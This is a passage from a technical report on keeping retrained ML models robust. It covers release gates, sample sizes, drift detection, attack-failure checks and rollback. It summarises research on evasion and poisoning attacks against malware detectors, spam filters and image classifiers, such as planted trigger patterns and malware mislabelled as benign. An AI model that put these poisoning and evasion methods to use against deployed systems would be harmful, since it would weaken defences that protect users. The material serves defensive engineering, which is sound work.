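Later work on malware has measured only clean negative flips. Ghiani and colleagues updated Android malware detectors on successive three-month batches of apps. About 3% to 6% of malware samples typically went from detected to missed at an update, depending on the detector and the update method. For one neural network on one dataset, adding the positive-congruent penalty cut the rate from 3.40% to 1.19%.

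The penalty also made some detectors worse at catching new malware. On a second dataset, it reduced negative flips from 2.09% to 0.76% among malware from current and later batches, but it also reduced the detection rate for that malware from 70.8% to 61.9%. Negative flips can fall partly because a detector that catches less malware has fewer detections to lose. A gate that limits negative flips should therefore also require a minimum detection rate.

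*MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language-model updates, found more negative flips when the new model's average gain was smaller. Adding classes to an image classifier can also cause negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that the classes then lie closer together, so a slight shift in the boundary between them can change an answer.

### Testing whether the average fell

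In the example of 1,000 images, the drop from 600 to 585 could be an accident of sampling. McNemar's test checks this using only the 75 images on which the two models' results differ. If neither model were better overall, each of these images would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. For $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(45-30)^2}{45+30}=\frac{225}{75}=3.0.$$

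Chance alone would produce a value this large about 8% of the time, so the drop in the average is inconclusive by the usual 5% standard. There is less doubt that some images lose protection. If the attack results are correct, the share that do is between about 3.2% and 5.8%, allowing for sampling error.

Pairing the results makes the comparison more precise. If the operator treated them as two independent samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about half the time. The 925 images on which the models agree don't help show which model is better, but they add noise to an unpaired comparison.

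A larger sample can settle the question. With 2,000 images and the same proportions, there would be 90 losses and 60 gains. The statistic would then be 6.0, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. By the same test, the RobustBench update with 126 losses and 144 gains has a statistic of only 1.2, so its apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

### How many test inputs a gate needs

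A gate that requires a minimum robust accuracy needs a sample large enough to estimate it. Suppose the operator draws $n$ inputs independently and scores each one 1 if the model withstands the attack and 0 if it does not. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the measured share $\hat p$ is more than $e$ away from the true share $p$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge e\big)\le 2\exp(-2ne^2).$$

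Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability $d$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/d)}{2e^2}.$$

The true share is the model's accuracy under this particular attack on all inputs of the same kind. To estimate it to within one percentage point ($e=0.01$) with a failure probability of 0.001, the operator needs about 38,000 inputs. A larger sample does not correct for a weak attack.

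A pipeline usually tests many versions on the same inputs, and each test is another chance of a misleading result. If the operator tests 32 versions, none of which depends on earlier test results, allowing each test a $d/32$ probability of a misleading result keeps the total probability below $d$. The required sample size then rises to about 55,000.

The number of test inputs needed rises further if developers see whether each version passed and adjust the next one accordingly, because they may unintentionally select models that happen to suit the test inputs. One model is possible before the first test, two before the second, depending on whether the first passed, and $2^{31}$ before the 32nd. Altogether, fewer than $2^{32}$ models could ever reach the test. Allowing each a failure probability of $d/2^{32}$ keeps the total failure probability to at most $d$ and requires about 149,000 inputs.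 The number stays manageable because it depends on $d$ only through a logarithm.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) uses the same reasoning in a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. Its formula limits the error in one direction only, so it has $\ln(1/d)$ in place of $\ln(2/d)$ and needs about 3,500 fewer inputs. The table compares the two formulas for a failure probability of 0.001. The last column applies the two-sided formula to 10,000 inputs, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

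| Versions tested on the same inputs | Inputs for a 1-point error | Inputs in ease.ml/ci | Error with 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 | 34,500 | 1.9 points |
| 32, independent of earlier results | 55,300 | 51,900 | 2.4 points |
| 32, each shaped by earlier results | 148,900 | 145,400 | 3.9 points |

These guarantees rest on assumptions that a robustness test can easily break. The test inputs must resemble those the model will receive, but drift makes them less alike over time. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect drift. The guarantee in the last row also requires that developers learn only whether the model passed. If they see the exact robust accuracy, or retrain the model on the altered images that fooled it in the release test, far more information leaks and the bound no longer applies. The operator should therefore keep the release images separate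 from those used for repair.

### How ease.ml/ci reduces the cost

In ease.ml/ci, the user writes a condition for accepting a new model, such as being at least two points more accurate than the current one. The system calculates how many labelled test inputs are needed to check the condition and counts how often it has used them. When the test set reaches its limit on uses, the system prompts the user for a new one, and developers may use the old set for their own experiments.

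Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 tests practical for many users, but comparing two models to within one percentage point takes far more. With a failure probability of 0.0001, their basic method needs about 267,000 labels if the 32 versions are independent and 642,000 if earlier results influenced later versions. Comparing two models needs more labels than measuring one because the errors of the two estimates add up.

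To reduce the number of labels needed, the system first checks how often the two models give different answers on unlabelled inputs. If they differ too often, it rejects the candidate. If they differ on at most 10% of inputs, the difference in correctness is zero on at least 90% of inputs and so has low variance. Bennett's inequality uses this low variance to reduce the number of labels to about 29,000 for independent versions and 67,000 for dependent ones.

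The system can also postpone labelling and then label only the inputs on which the two models disagree. When both models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the label does not affect the comparison. In the same setting, a new version requires only about 2,200 labels.

A third way to reduce the sample size is to replace the test set as soon as a version passes. Developers then know only that every earlier version tested on the current set has failed, so there is one possible history of results instead of billions, and the required sample size falls to that for independent versions. This suits a gate that few candidates pass, since a pipeline whose monthly retraining nearly always passes would need a new test set almost every month.

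These savings apply only partly to attack tests. Two models that agree on clean images may disagree under attack, so the operator must run the attack to measure disagreement. In the RobustBench update with 126 losses and 144 gains, the results differed on 13.5% of the images. Low disagreement can still reduce the number of images required for the gate, but the operator must attack every image in the sample. The operator can reuse the old model's stored results if the attack suite has not changed.

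At the speed assumed earlier for AutoAttack, testing a model with 51% robust accuracy takes nearly 8 hours on one GPU for 55,300 images and 21 hours for 148,900. An operator who cannot spare that much GPU time can accept a larger error, since allowing an error of two points instead of one requires only a quarter as many images.

### When a model passes because the attack failed

A retrained model can pass the gate because something in it stops the attack from working properly. Suppose a new version of the intrusion detector rounds both features to one decimal place before computing the original score, $s=2x_1-x_2-0.5$. A tiny change to a feature now usually doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero. FGSM therefore leaves the malicious connection $(0.7,\,0.4)$ unchanged, the detector catches it, and the test records a success.

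The detector is as easy to fool as before. The saved attack input $(0.5,\,0.6)$ still scores $-0.1$ and gets through, so replaying it exposes the fault. A gradient-free attack that tries random changes of up to 0.2 in each feature also exposes it. About one in 21 of these changes succeeds, so 200 attempts will almost certainly include at least one success.

The operator should compare the attacks' results image by image. A random search uses less information about the model than an attack that can read its gradients. If the random search fools the model on many images where the gradient-based attack could not, the gradient-based attack is probably not working properly. This is a reason to keep AutoAttack's gradient-free component in the suite even when it rarely succeeds on images that the other attacks missed.

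*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) identifies six ways a gradient-based attack can fail and gives an automatic warning sign and a remedy for each.

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | When computing the gradient, treat that part as if it left its input unchanged |
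| The loss changes erratically from point to point | At 100 points very close to the input, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random variations |
| The code returns the last point it tried | An earlier point fooled the model | Keep the best point |
| The attack stops too soon | The last 10 steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
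| The attack ignores part of the defence | Its result fools a simplified copy but not the real model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack gets stuck where the loss is flat | It fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

Even a careful operator can get wrong results from bad attack code. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries, including IBM's ART, returned the last point the attack reached instead of the best one it found.

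Their procedure checks for the first two signs on a small sample before the full attack, since either fault would make the run worthless. It checks for the next three after the run and repeats the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails with no sign of trouble, it tries an unlimited attack on a small sample. Choosing a different loss or including the whole defence still requires an expert. A release gate can treat any warning as a missing result, so the candidate waits until someone repairs the test.

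Replay can also mislead, because a model can withstand a saved attack yet be easier to fool with a fresh one, as the earlier example of the retrained detector showed. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which two small neural networks were trained differently. The first was trained on a fixed collection of PGD inputs computed from an ordinary model, and the second had ordinary adversarial training, with fresh attacks throughout. Fresh attacks at a budget of 0.2 had a success rate of 78.8% against the first network and 1.9% against the second. A model trained on the operator's archive of old attacks may therefore do well on replay and badly against a real attacker.

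### Setting the thresholds

An absolute threshold sets a fixed minimum, such as 55% robust accuracy. In the example of 1,000 images, the new model passes with 58.5%. The rule is easy to state and stops a slow decline at the minimum, but it allows robust accuracy to fall all the way to that minimum in one release. The result also depends on the attack suite, since adding a stronger attack may push even the deployed model below the threshold.

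A relative threshold compares the candidate with the deployed model, for example by allowing a drop of at most one percentage point. If both models face the same attacks, the comparison stays fair when the suite changes. However, small losses can accumulate. A model that starts at 60% and loses one point a month will have 48% after a year without breaking the rule. Using both thresholds, or comparing each candidate with the best version so far, prevents this.

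The gate also needs a rule for uncertain results. In the example, the change in robust accuracy is $-1.5$ points, with a 95% interval from about $-3.2$ to $+0.2$. A limit of $-1$ lies inside the interval, so the test does not show whether the candidate meets it. In ease.ml/ci, the user decides in advance whether such a result counts as a pass or a fail. For a security model, it is usually safer to count it as a fail and keep the old version, unless the old version has an urgent weakness that the new one repairs.

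An operator can also limit the losses directly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work by Xie and colleagues that trains the updated model under a set limit on the negative flip rate. A gate can apply the same kind of limit after training. A gate that allowed robustness negative flips on at most 3% of inputs would reject the model in the example, even though the evidence of a lower average is inconclusive.

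Per-group thresholds apply a rule separately to each class, kind of attack or group of users. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images show trucks, and the new model loses 20 that the current model classified correctly and gains 2 that it misclassified. On the other 900 images, the new model loses 25 and gains 28. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points, but accuracy on trucks falls by 18. McNemar's statistic for the trucks is $18^2/22\approx14.7$, and chance alone would produce a value at least this large about once in 8,000 tests. That is convincing even after allowing for the extra chances of a false alarm from testing ten classes. Separate thresholds for each attack also catch losses that an average could hide. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) found that learning a new attack can reduce protection against an earlier one.

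For malware detectors, the obvious groups are malicious and harmless apps. In one of the basic updates that Ghiani and colleagues measured, 3.17% of malicious apps and 0.48% of harmless ones went from correctly classified to misclassified. Their dataset has nine harmless apps for every malicious one, so among 10,000 apps the updated model would miss about 32 malicious apps that the old model caught and raise about 43 new false alarms. A single negative flip rate across all apps would be 0.75%, which would hide the difference between the groups. Testing by group takes more inputs, since each group needs as many as the whole test would for the same precision.

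### Three successive checks in a steel plant

*Testing of Machine Learning Models with Limited Samples* (Chatterjee, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes a working gate at the Swedish steel company Uddeholms. A model uses data from the first minute of pumping air out of a furnace to predict the lowest pressure the pump will reach after twenty minutes. Each furnace provides only a few hundred examples a year, so the researchers generated 100,000 synthetic ones from the physics of vacuum pumps. The gate has three checks, which software testers call oracles.

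The first oracle rejects any model that predicts a negative pressure, which is physically impossible. The second compares predictions with real measurements, using limits set by the plant's experts, including an average error of at most 1.5 millibars. The third estimates how much of the space of synthetic examples the model predicts to within 1 millibar, and requires this volume to reach a minimum. A model must pass all three, and if several do, the one with the largest volume is selected.

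Two of the six candidates passed, both trained on synthetic data. A neural network trained only on real data failed the first oracle. Another model had by far the largest volume in the third oracle but missed one of the accuracy limits on real data, so a gate with only the third oracle would have chosen it. The plant's system retrains the model every few months and automatically deploys a version that passes.

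The design puts the simplest check first and requires the model to pass on both real and synthetic data. But all three oracles use absolute thresholds, so a new version could pass and still be worse than the one it replaces. They test robustness to changed operating conditions, not to attacks, so an operator who expects attacks would have to add an attack test as a fourth oracle.

### Legal rules on changes planned in advance

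For some products, the law also affects whether a retrained model may replace the current one. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, including certain systems used in medical devices, recruitment and critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. It also requires providers to address data poisoning, adversarial examples and other threats where appropriate. It sets no numerical thresholds, so providers have to choose and justify their own.

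After any substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

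The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without a new application for each. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

A release gate can be part of such a protocol. The manufacturer of a model that reads medical scans could plan to retrain it on new scans from the same types of scanner. The protocol could then specify the test images, the attacks, the minimum robust accuracy, the limit on negative flips for each group of patients, and what happens if a candidate fails. Extending the model to a type of scanner outside the plan would generally require a new application, even if the retrained model passed every test.

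## Detecting an attack in production and starting retraining

A release gate can only test a model against attacks the operator knows. Once the model is in service, someone may attack it in a way that no test covered, or drift may reduce its accuracy. Some pipelines therefore monitor the deployed model's performance and automatically start retraining when the measurement crosses a limit.

### A pipeline that retrains when accuracy falls

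Bouras and colleagues, who retrained the digit classifier discussed earlier, built such a loop with Kubeflow. The platform runs each job in a pod, an isolated unit that it can start and remove as needed. One pod trains the original model on trusted data, then saves the model and its accuracy on unaltered images to shared storage. An inference pod loads the model, answers requests, and compares the model's accuracy on incoming data with the saved baseline. If accuracy falls by more than 5%, the inference pod calls a defender component, and Kubeflow starts a temporary pod that loads the original model and fine-tunes it by adversarial training with 20-step PGD.

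The attacker in the threat model is an insider who can start pods on the same cluster. The insider copies the model from shared storage, uses it to generate adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and uploads them to the system's dataset registry.

They tested the repair on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For each of three attack strengths, they fine-tuned the model with perturbation budgets smaller than, equal to and larger than that strength. Strengths and budgets are the largest change to a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other figures are accuracies in percent.

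| FGSM strength | Original model under attack | Training budget | Hardened model, unaltered images | Hardened model, attack computed from itself | Hardened model, attack computed from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 64.36 | 0.10 | 99.37 | 89.66 | 91.77 |
| 0.15 | 64.36 | 0.15 | 99.18 | 92.42 | 94.56 |
| 0.15 | 64.36 | 0.20 | 98.96 | 92.66 | 95.09 |
| 0.20 | 48.36 | 0.15 | 99.22 | 87.36 | 90.98 |
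| 0.20 | 48.36 | 0.20 | 98.96 | 88.57 | 92.86 |
| 0.20 | 48.36 | 0.25 | 98.74 | 88.47 | 92.84 |
| 0.25 | 33.43 | 0.20 | 99.00 | 83.01 | 88.15 |
| 0.25 | 33.43 | 0.25 | 98.83 | 83.27 | 89.40 |
| 0.25 | 33.43 | 0.30 | 98.55 | 82.22 | 89.81 |

Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy. At an attack strength of 0.20, fine-tuning with the same budget raised accuracy under attack from 48.36% to 88.57%, even in the white-box test, where the attack uses the fine-tuned model's own gradients. Accuracy on unaltered images was lower with larger budgets, falling from 99.22% at 0.15 to 98.74% at 0.25. The table has no such figure for the original model, so the total loss of accuracy on unaltered images from fine-tuning is unknown.

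### Which perturbation budget to train with

Bouras and colleagues conclude that the training budget should match the attack's strength or slightly exceed it. Their white-box results are a good reason not to train below that strength, since a budget 0.05 too small lowered accuracy by 2.76, 1.21 and 0.26 percentage points at the three attack strengths.

There is much less evidence for setting the budget above the attack's strength. A budget 0.05 above it raised white-box accuracy by 0.24 percentage points at strength 0.15, but lowered it by 0.10 points at 0.20 and by 1.05 points at 0.25. If the tests used MNIST's standard test set of 10,000 images, the 0.10-point drop is ten images, while sampling error alone is about 0.6 points either way.

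The training settings raise another doubt. Twenty PGD steps of size 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.20 from where it starts. Bouras and colleagues do not mention a random starting point, and without one, budgets of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 produce the same training attack. Any differences between those rows would then come from random variation between training runs.

The hardened models were also tested only against FGSM. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did much worse under 20-step PGD than under FGSM, so the white-box figures here probably overstate the protection. MNIST is also an easy dataset, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white and small changes do little to hide a digit.

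If hardening lowers accuracy as little as it seems to on MNIST, the operator could deploy the hardened model from the start. Waiting for an attack makes more sense when hardening lowers accuracy much more, as it did on CIFAR-10, or when nobody foresaw the attack.

### What an accuracy trigger needs

To measure accuracy on live inputs, the monitor needs their correct labels soon after they arrive. Live traffic, unlike MNIST, comes without labels, and Bouras and colleagues do not say where the labels would come from. Park and Paul faced the same gap earlier, in *Continuous Adaptation for Machine Learning System to Data Changes* (2021). Their pipeline retrains an image classifier when its accuracy on new images falls below 90%. They explained that experts would normally supply the labels, but for their demonstration they pretended that the labels already existed.

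Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that card issuers learn which payments were fraudulent only after days or weeks, when customers report them, and that clinical outcomes can take months or years. An accuracy trigger cannot react to an attack until these outcomes are known.

The monitor also needs enough labelled images in each check to avoid frequent false alarms. Suppose the original digit classifier is 99% accurate on unaltered images and the trigger fires when accuracy falls by more than five percentage points. If each check uses 20 images, two errors fire the trigger, which would happen in about 1.7% of checks even without an attack. Hourly checks would then cause a false alarm every two or three days. With 100 images per check, the trigger fires only after seven errors, and a false alarm occurs about once in 14,000 checks.

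An attacker can stay below the five-point limit by sending few attack images. At FGSM strength 0.20, overall accuracy falls by about half a point for each percentage point of traffic made up of attack images. The fall therefore stays under five points if attack images are less than about 10% of traffic, even though more than half of them succeed. An operator can reduce this risk by measuring accuracy separately for each account or type of input, but this requires more labels.

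When the attack makes up most of the traffic, the trigger fires again as soon as the repair is finished, unless the operator changes the baseline or the limit. If every input is an attack image, the hardened model's accuracy is at best 88.57% in the white-box test, still more than ten points below the baseline.

Retraining is also slow compared with attacking. The fine-tuning takes 20 rounds through the data instead of 10, with 20 PGD steps before each update, so it needs about 42 times the computation of the original training. At the 10,000 passes a second assumed earlier, that is about 84 minutes for MNIST's 60,000 training images. The insider can copy the hardened model from the same storage as the original, then compute a new FGSM image with one gradient. Revoking the insider's access would be quicker, and it is still necessary after retraining.

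The operator can slow an outside attack while the model retrains. In *Attacks against machine learning*, based on work on Google's anti-abuse systems, Bursztein (2018) recommends limiting how many inputs each user can test and withholding details such as confidence values. Attackers respond by buying accounts and internet addresses, so such limits mostly just delay the attack.

### Signals that do not need labels

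When labels are missing, operators use indirect signals. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, lists methods based on the model's uncertainty, a second model, and learned estimates of performance. Many systems also compare the statistics of incoming data with those of the training data.

A common statistic is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts a feature's values into bins and compares each bin's share of the current data, $c_i$, with its share of the reference data, $r_i$:

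$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (c_i-r_i)\ln\frac{c_i}{r_i}.$$

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 counts as a significant shift. Small batches can exceed this threshold by chance. With ten equally full bins and a batch of 50 records, sampling noise alone produces an average PSI of about $9/50=0.18$, so when a monitor checks many features, some will usually exceed 0.2.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often this happens. He simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features, drawing every batch from the reference data so that any alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm.

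| Detector | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new data from old and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. Despite its name, it involves no attack. When Singh shifted the age feature by up to 20 years, adversarial validation detected the change on at most 46% of days. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected it on up to 90%. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all features jointly, almost never raised an alarm, whether or not the data had shifted.

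These results come from one dataset and a change to one feature, so the ranking may differ elsewhere. Singh also reports that correcting the thresholds for multiple tests greatly reduces false alarms, but his detailed counts are the same with and without the correction.

A model's confidence can also substitute for labels. If its confidence scores are well calibrated, their average estimates its accuracy, so 100 answers with an average confidence of 97% should contain about 97 correct ones. Solozobov points out that calibration gets worse when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, and that the estimate then tends to be too high. An evasion attack can also make the estimate too high, because maximising the loss pushes the model towards high confidence in a wrong answer.

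Solozobov tested a combination of label-free signals on about 590,000 online payments, with artificially added drift and labels withheld for 30 to 180 days. The combination detected every change that affected the inputs. It never detected a change that affected only which payments were fraudulent, and no method that uses only the inputs could have. Fraudsters try to cause this kind of change when they imitate ordinary payments.

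An attacker who searches by trial and error for an input that fools the model sends many nearly identical queries, and this pattern can reveal the attack. However, harmless users also send similar inputs, such as successive frames of a video. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested detectors on sequences of 50 queries. Blacklight, an earlier detector that relies on similarity alone, flagged all the highly similar sequences, including harmless ones. Making it less sensitive reduced the false alarms but let more attacks through.

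The newer detector adds a second check that filters out similar but harmless sequences, and it flagged none of the 300 harmless sequences in the test. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean up to 1,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives 100,000 sequences a day. Neither detector would detect the insider in the Kubeflow system, because the insider computes the attack on a private copy and sends only finished images.

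### Telling an attack from drift

The right repair depends on why accuracy fell. Adversarial training helps against evasion, but a model facing new kinds of input needs new labelled data instead. A broken sensor or faulty data feed requires no retraining. The Kubeflow trigger monitors only accuracy, so it starts adversarial training whatever the cause.

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a study of network attack detection, distinguishes data drift, in which known behaviours become more or less frequent, from concept drift, in which the behaviours themselves change. If a company installs backup software that holds connections open for hours, the intrusion detector from the earlier examples faces data drift. If intruders take over a remote maintenance tool whose connections used to be harmless, the detector faces concept drift, because the correct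 label has changed even though the features may look the same. In security, an attacker can therefore cause concept drift, and the team running the detector has to decide which repair it needs.

Running a hardened copy of a model alongside the original can help an operator identify gradient-based evasion without any labels, because an attack can make the two disagree much more often. At FGSM strength 0.20, the original digit classifier was right on 48.36% of the attack images and the hardened one on 92.86% of the same images, so they must have disagreed on at least 44.5%. On unaltered images both are right about 99% of the time, so they can disagree on at most about 2%. Ordinary drift is more likely to mislead both models, although it can also make them disagree. An attacker who knows about the second model can look for images that fool both.

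Errors concentrated in a few new accounts suggest an attack, while errors that begin minutes after a software change suggest a fault. Even experienced engineers can misread these signs. In November 2025, a faulty file for a bot-detection model took down much of the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The company rebuilt the file every five minutes and sometimes produced a good version, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Its engineers first suspected a large attack.

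*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that common drift detectors miss drift that follows certain patterns. For example, a detector that compares each day's traffic with the previous day's will miss a change that repeats within every day.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied attackers who must avoid both a malware classifier and a drift detector. The detector ranked each month's files by how unusual they looked, and analysts inspected the top 500. Larger changes to a malicious file generally fooled the classifier more often. However, they could also raise the file's rank in one detector, CADE, because the file no longer resembled known harmless ones. Another detector, Transcendent, uses distance from a decision boundary and could treat the same unusual files as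 normal. A drift detector can thus limit the attacker's choices, but the protection depends on how it measures drift.

### How attackers exploit the retraining loop

An attacker may want to trigger retraining, and can do so by sending unusual but harmless inputs to a detector based on input statistics. Each retraining run uses computing time and may replace a good model with a worse one. These inputs can also use up analysts' time. If analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files, an attacker who submits 500 strange but harmless files may push real malware off the list. The operator can limit the damage by capping how often the pipeline retrains, requiring two independent signals before it starts, and sending every retrained model through the usual release gate.

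Poisoning the new training data does more lasting harm. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz tested a malware detector that learns from a feed of new files (*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, 2026). They slightly altered malicious programs without breaking them and added them to the feed labelled "benign". When these files made up 2.85% of the training data, the retrained detector caught 86.03% of malware, down from 94.72%.

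The drop in detection seems to come from a higher alarm threshold, which rose from 0.60 to 0.79. False alarms on harmless files also fell, from 3.20% to 0.92%, while the detector's ability to rank malicious files above harmless ones barely changed. A pipeline that sets its threshold to keep false alarms low will raise it if the data contains malware labelled as harmless, because every detection of such a file looks like a false alarm. Setting the threshold on a small, trusted set of files would probably recover much of the lost detection. In the same experiment, poisoned files with correct labels did little harm.

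Correct labels do not always prevent poisoning. Yang and colleagues planted a pattern in harmless programs and let the victim label them correctly as benign. The retrained classifier learned to associate the pattern with harmless software, so the attacker could then add it to malware. On one dataset, a small pattern fooled the classifier on 77.7% of malicious files without any poisoning and on 85.5% after the victim retrained on 1,000 planted files. On another, the rate rose from 72.1% to 87.8% with 4,000 planted files. The experiment favoured the attacker, since all the files added at retraining were poisoned. But the pipeline chose the most unusual files for retraining, so an attacker would benefit from making planted files look like drift.

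Bursztein reports that advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to shift the decision boundary of Gmail's production spam filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He does not report how successful they were, but he describes three safeguards. The operator limits how much of the training data can come from any one user or small group, compares the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and releases the new one only if it passes a test on a curated "golden" dataset of attacks and normal messages.

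### Quarantine and data provenance

Quarantine keeps new records out of the training set until the operator checks them. Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter made of three models, each trained on different features of files from a separate dataset. A file enters training only if all three agree on it, and the operator can send the rest for manual analysis. The filter stopped 95.6% of poisoned files and kept 84.5% of clean ones, so if 100,000 clean files arrived each day, 15,500 would wait for review or go unused.

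The 95.6% applies to the most heavily altered files, which had eight extra sections and eight additions to the list of imported library functions. The most harmful poison had only two additions to that list and no extra sections. A filter's success against conspicuous poison may therefore be weak evidence that it would catch the most harmful kind.

Waiting before retraining on new data also helps, because labels often become more accurate with time. For example, a fraud team can hold back recent payments until the period for customer complaints has passed, but the model then learns about real new attacks later. An operator can shorten the wait only for records from trusted sources.

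This requires data provenance, a record of where each training example came from, when it arrived and who or what assigned its label. The operator can then cap each source's share of the data, delete everything from a source that turns out to be hostile, and identify the model versions trained on it. Provenance has to cover the label as well as the file. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made small changes that reversed antivirus programs' verdicts. Detectors trained on those verdicts misclassified 92.08% of the files the attackers had chosen.

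### Rolling back to an earlier version

If a bad version reaches production despite these checks, the quickest repair is usually to restore an earlier one, but finding out what to restore can take longer than restoring it. In the Cloudflare outage, the first errors reached customers at 11:28 and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers identified the faulty file as the cause only around 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files, which was necessary because the next faulty file would have overwritten the good one. By 14:30 they had distributed an older, working version. Cloudflare has since changed its systems to fall back on the last known good configuration where possible.

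Poisoning makes it harder to identify the last good version. Suppose a pipeline retrains every Sunday, poisoned records enter on Tuesday 3 March, and the operator discovers them on Friday 20 March. The versions of 8 and 15 March were both trained on the poisoned records, so the operator has to return to the version of 1 March. The operator must also remove the poisoned records from the stored data, or the next retraining will bring the problem back.

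The restored version may be vulnerable to attacks that later versions had learned to resist, so the operator should run the current attack suite on it. If it does badly, the operator should limit access to the service until a clean retrained model has passed the release gate.

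## Choosing a defence from a forecast of the attack

Repeated retraining can leave an operator with several usable models, each hardened against different attacks. If the operator can estimate which attack is coming, they can deploy the model that resists it best. Whether this is wise depends on how much the models differ and how reliable the forecast is.

### A table of defences and attacks

The operator can compare defences in a table with a row for each defence, a column for each attack, and the measured robust accuracy in each cell. Different strengths of one attack can have separate columns. The table below gives accuracies, in percent, for four CIFAR-10 models from *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. The $\ell_\infty$ attack changes each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps, while the spatial attack StAdv shifts pixels slightly to bend the image.

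| Model | Latest training | Unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$ | StAdv | Hours for this update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Newest attack only ($\ell_\infty$) | 87.99 | 41.63 | 11.17 | 1.57 |
| Stabilised | Newest attack only, with a penalty when an attack shifts the model's scores | 88.74 | 42.08 | 47.33 | 2.26 |
| Balanced | All known attacks, with the same penalty | 86.57 | 36.59 | 61.55 | 2.87 |
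| Worst-attack | The most damaging known attack on each image | 83.16 | 36.90 | 56.68 | 5.62 |

Let $R(d,a)$ be the robust accuracy of defence $d$ under attack $a$, and $p_a$ the forecast probability of that attack. An operator who trusts the forecast can choose the defence with the highest expected accuracy, $\sum_a p_a R(d,a)$. One who doesn't can choose the best worst case, which is the highest value of $\min_a R(d,a)$. A compromise is to minimise the largest regret,

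$$\max_a\Big[\max_{d'}R(d',a)-R(d,a)\Big],$$

where regret is the accuracy lost by not having deployed the best model for the attack that actually came.

| Model | Average if both attacks are equally likely | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 26.40 | 11.17 | 50.38 |
| Stabilised | 44.71 | 42.08 | 14.22 |
| Balanced | 49.07 | 36.59 | 5.49 |
| Worst-attack | 46.79 | 36.90 | 5.18 |

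Each rule picks a different model. The balanced model has the best average, the stabilised model has the best worst case, and the worst-attack model has the least regret. The worst-attack model's regret is only 0.31 percentage points lower than the balanced model's, a difference within the sampling error of a test on 10,000 images.

All three rules assume that the attacker uses one kind of attack. An attacker who can try several on each image needs only one to succeed, so the relevant figure is union accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack in a set. Union accuracy over these two attacks and a third that limits the Euclidean size of the change is 36.66% for the stabilised model, 35.68% for the balanced model and 7.95% for the specialised one. The balanced model's large advantage under StAdv does not help on images where the $\ell_\infty$ attack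 succeeds.

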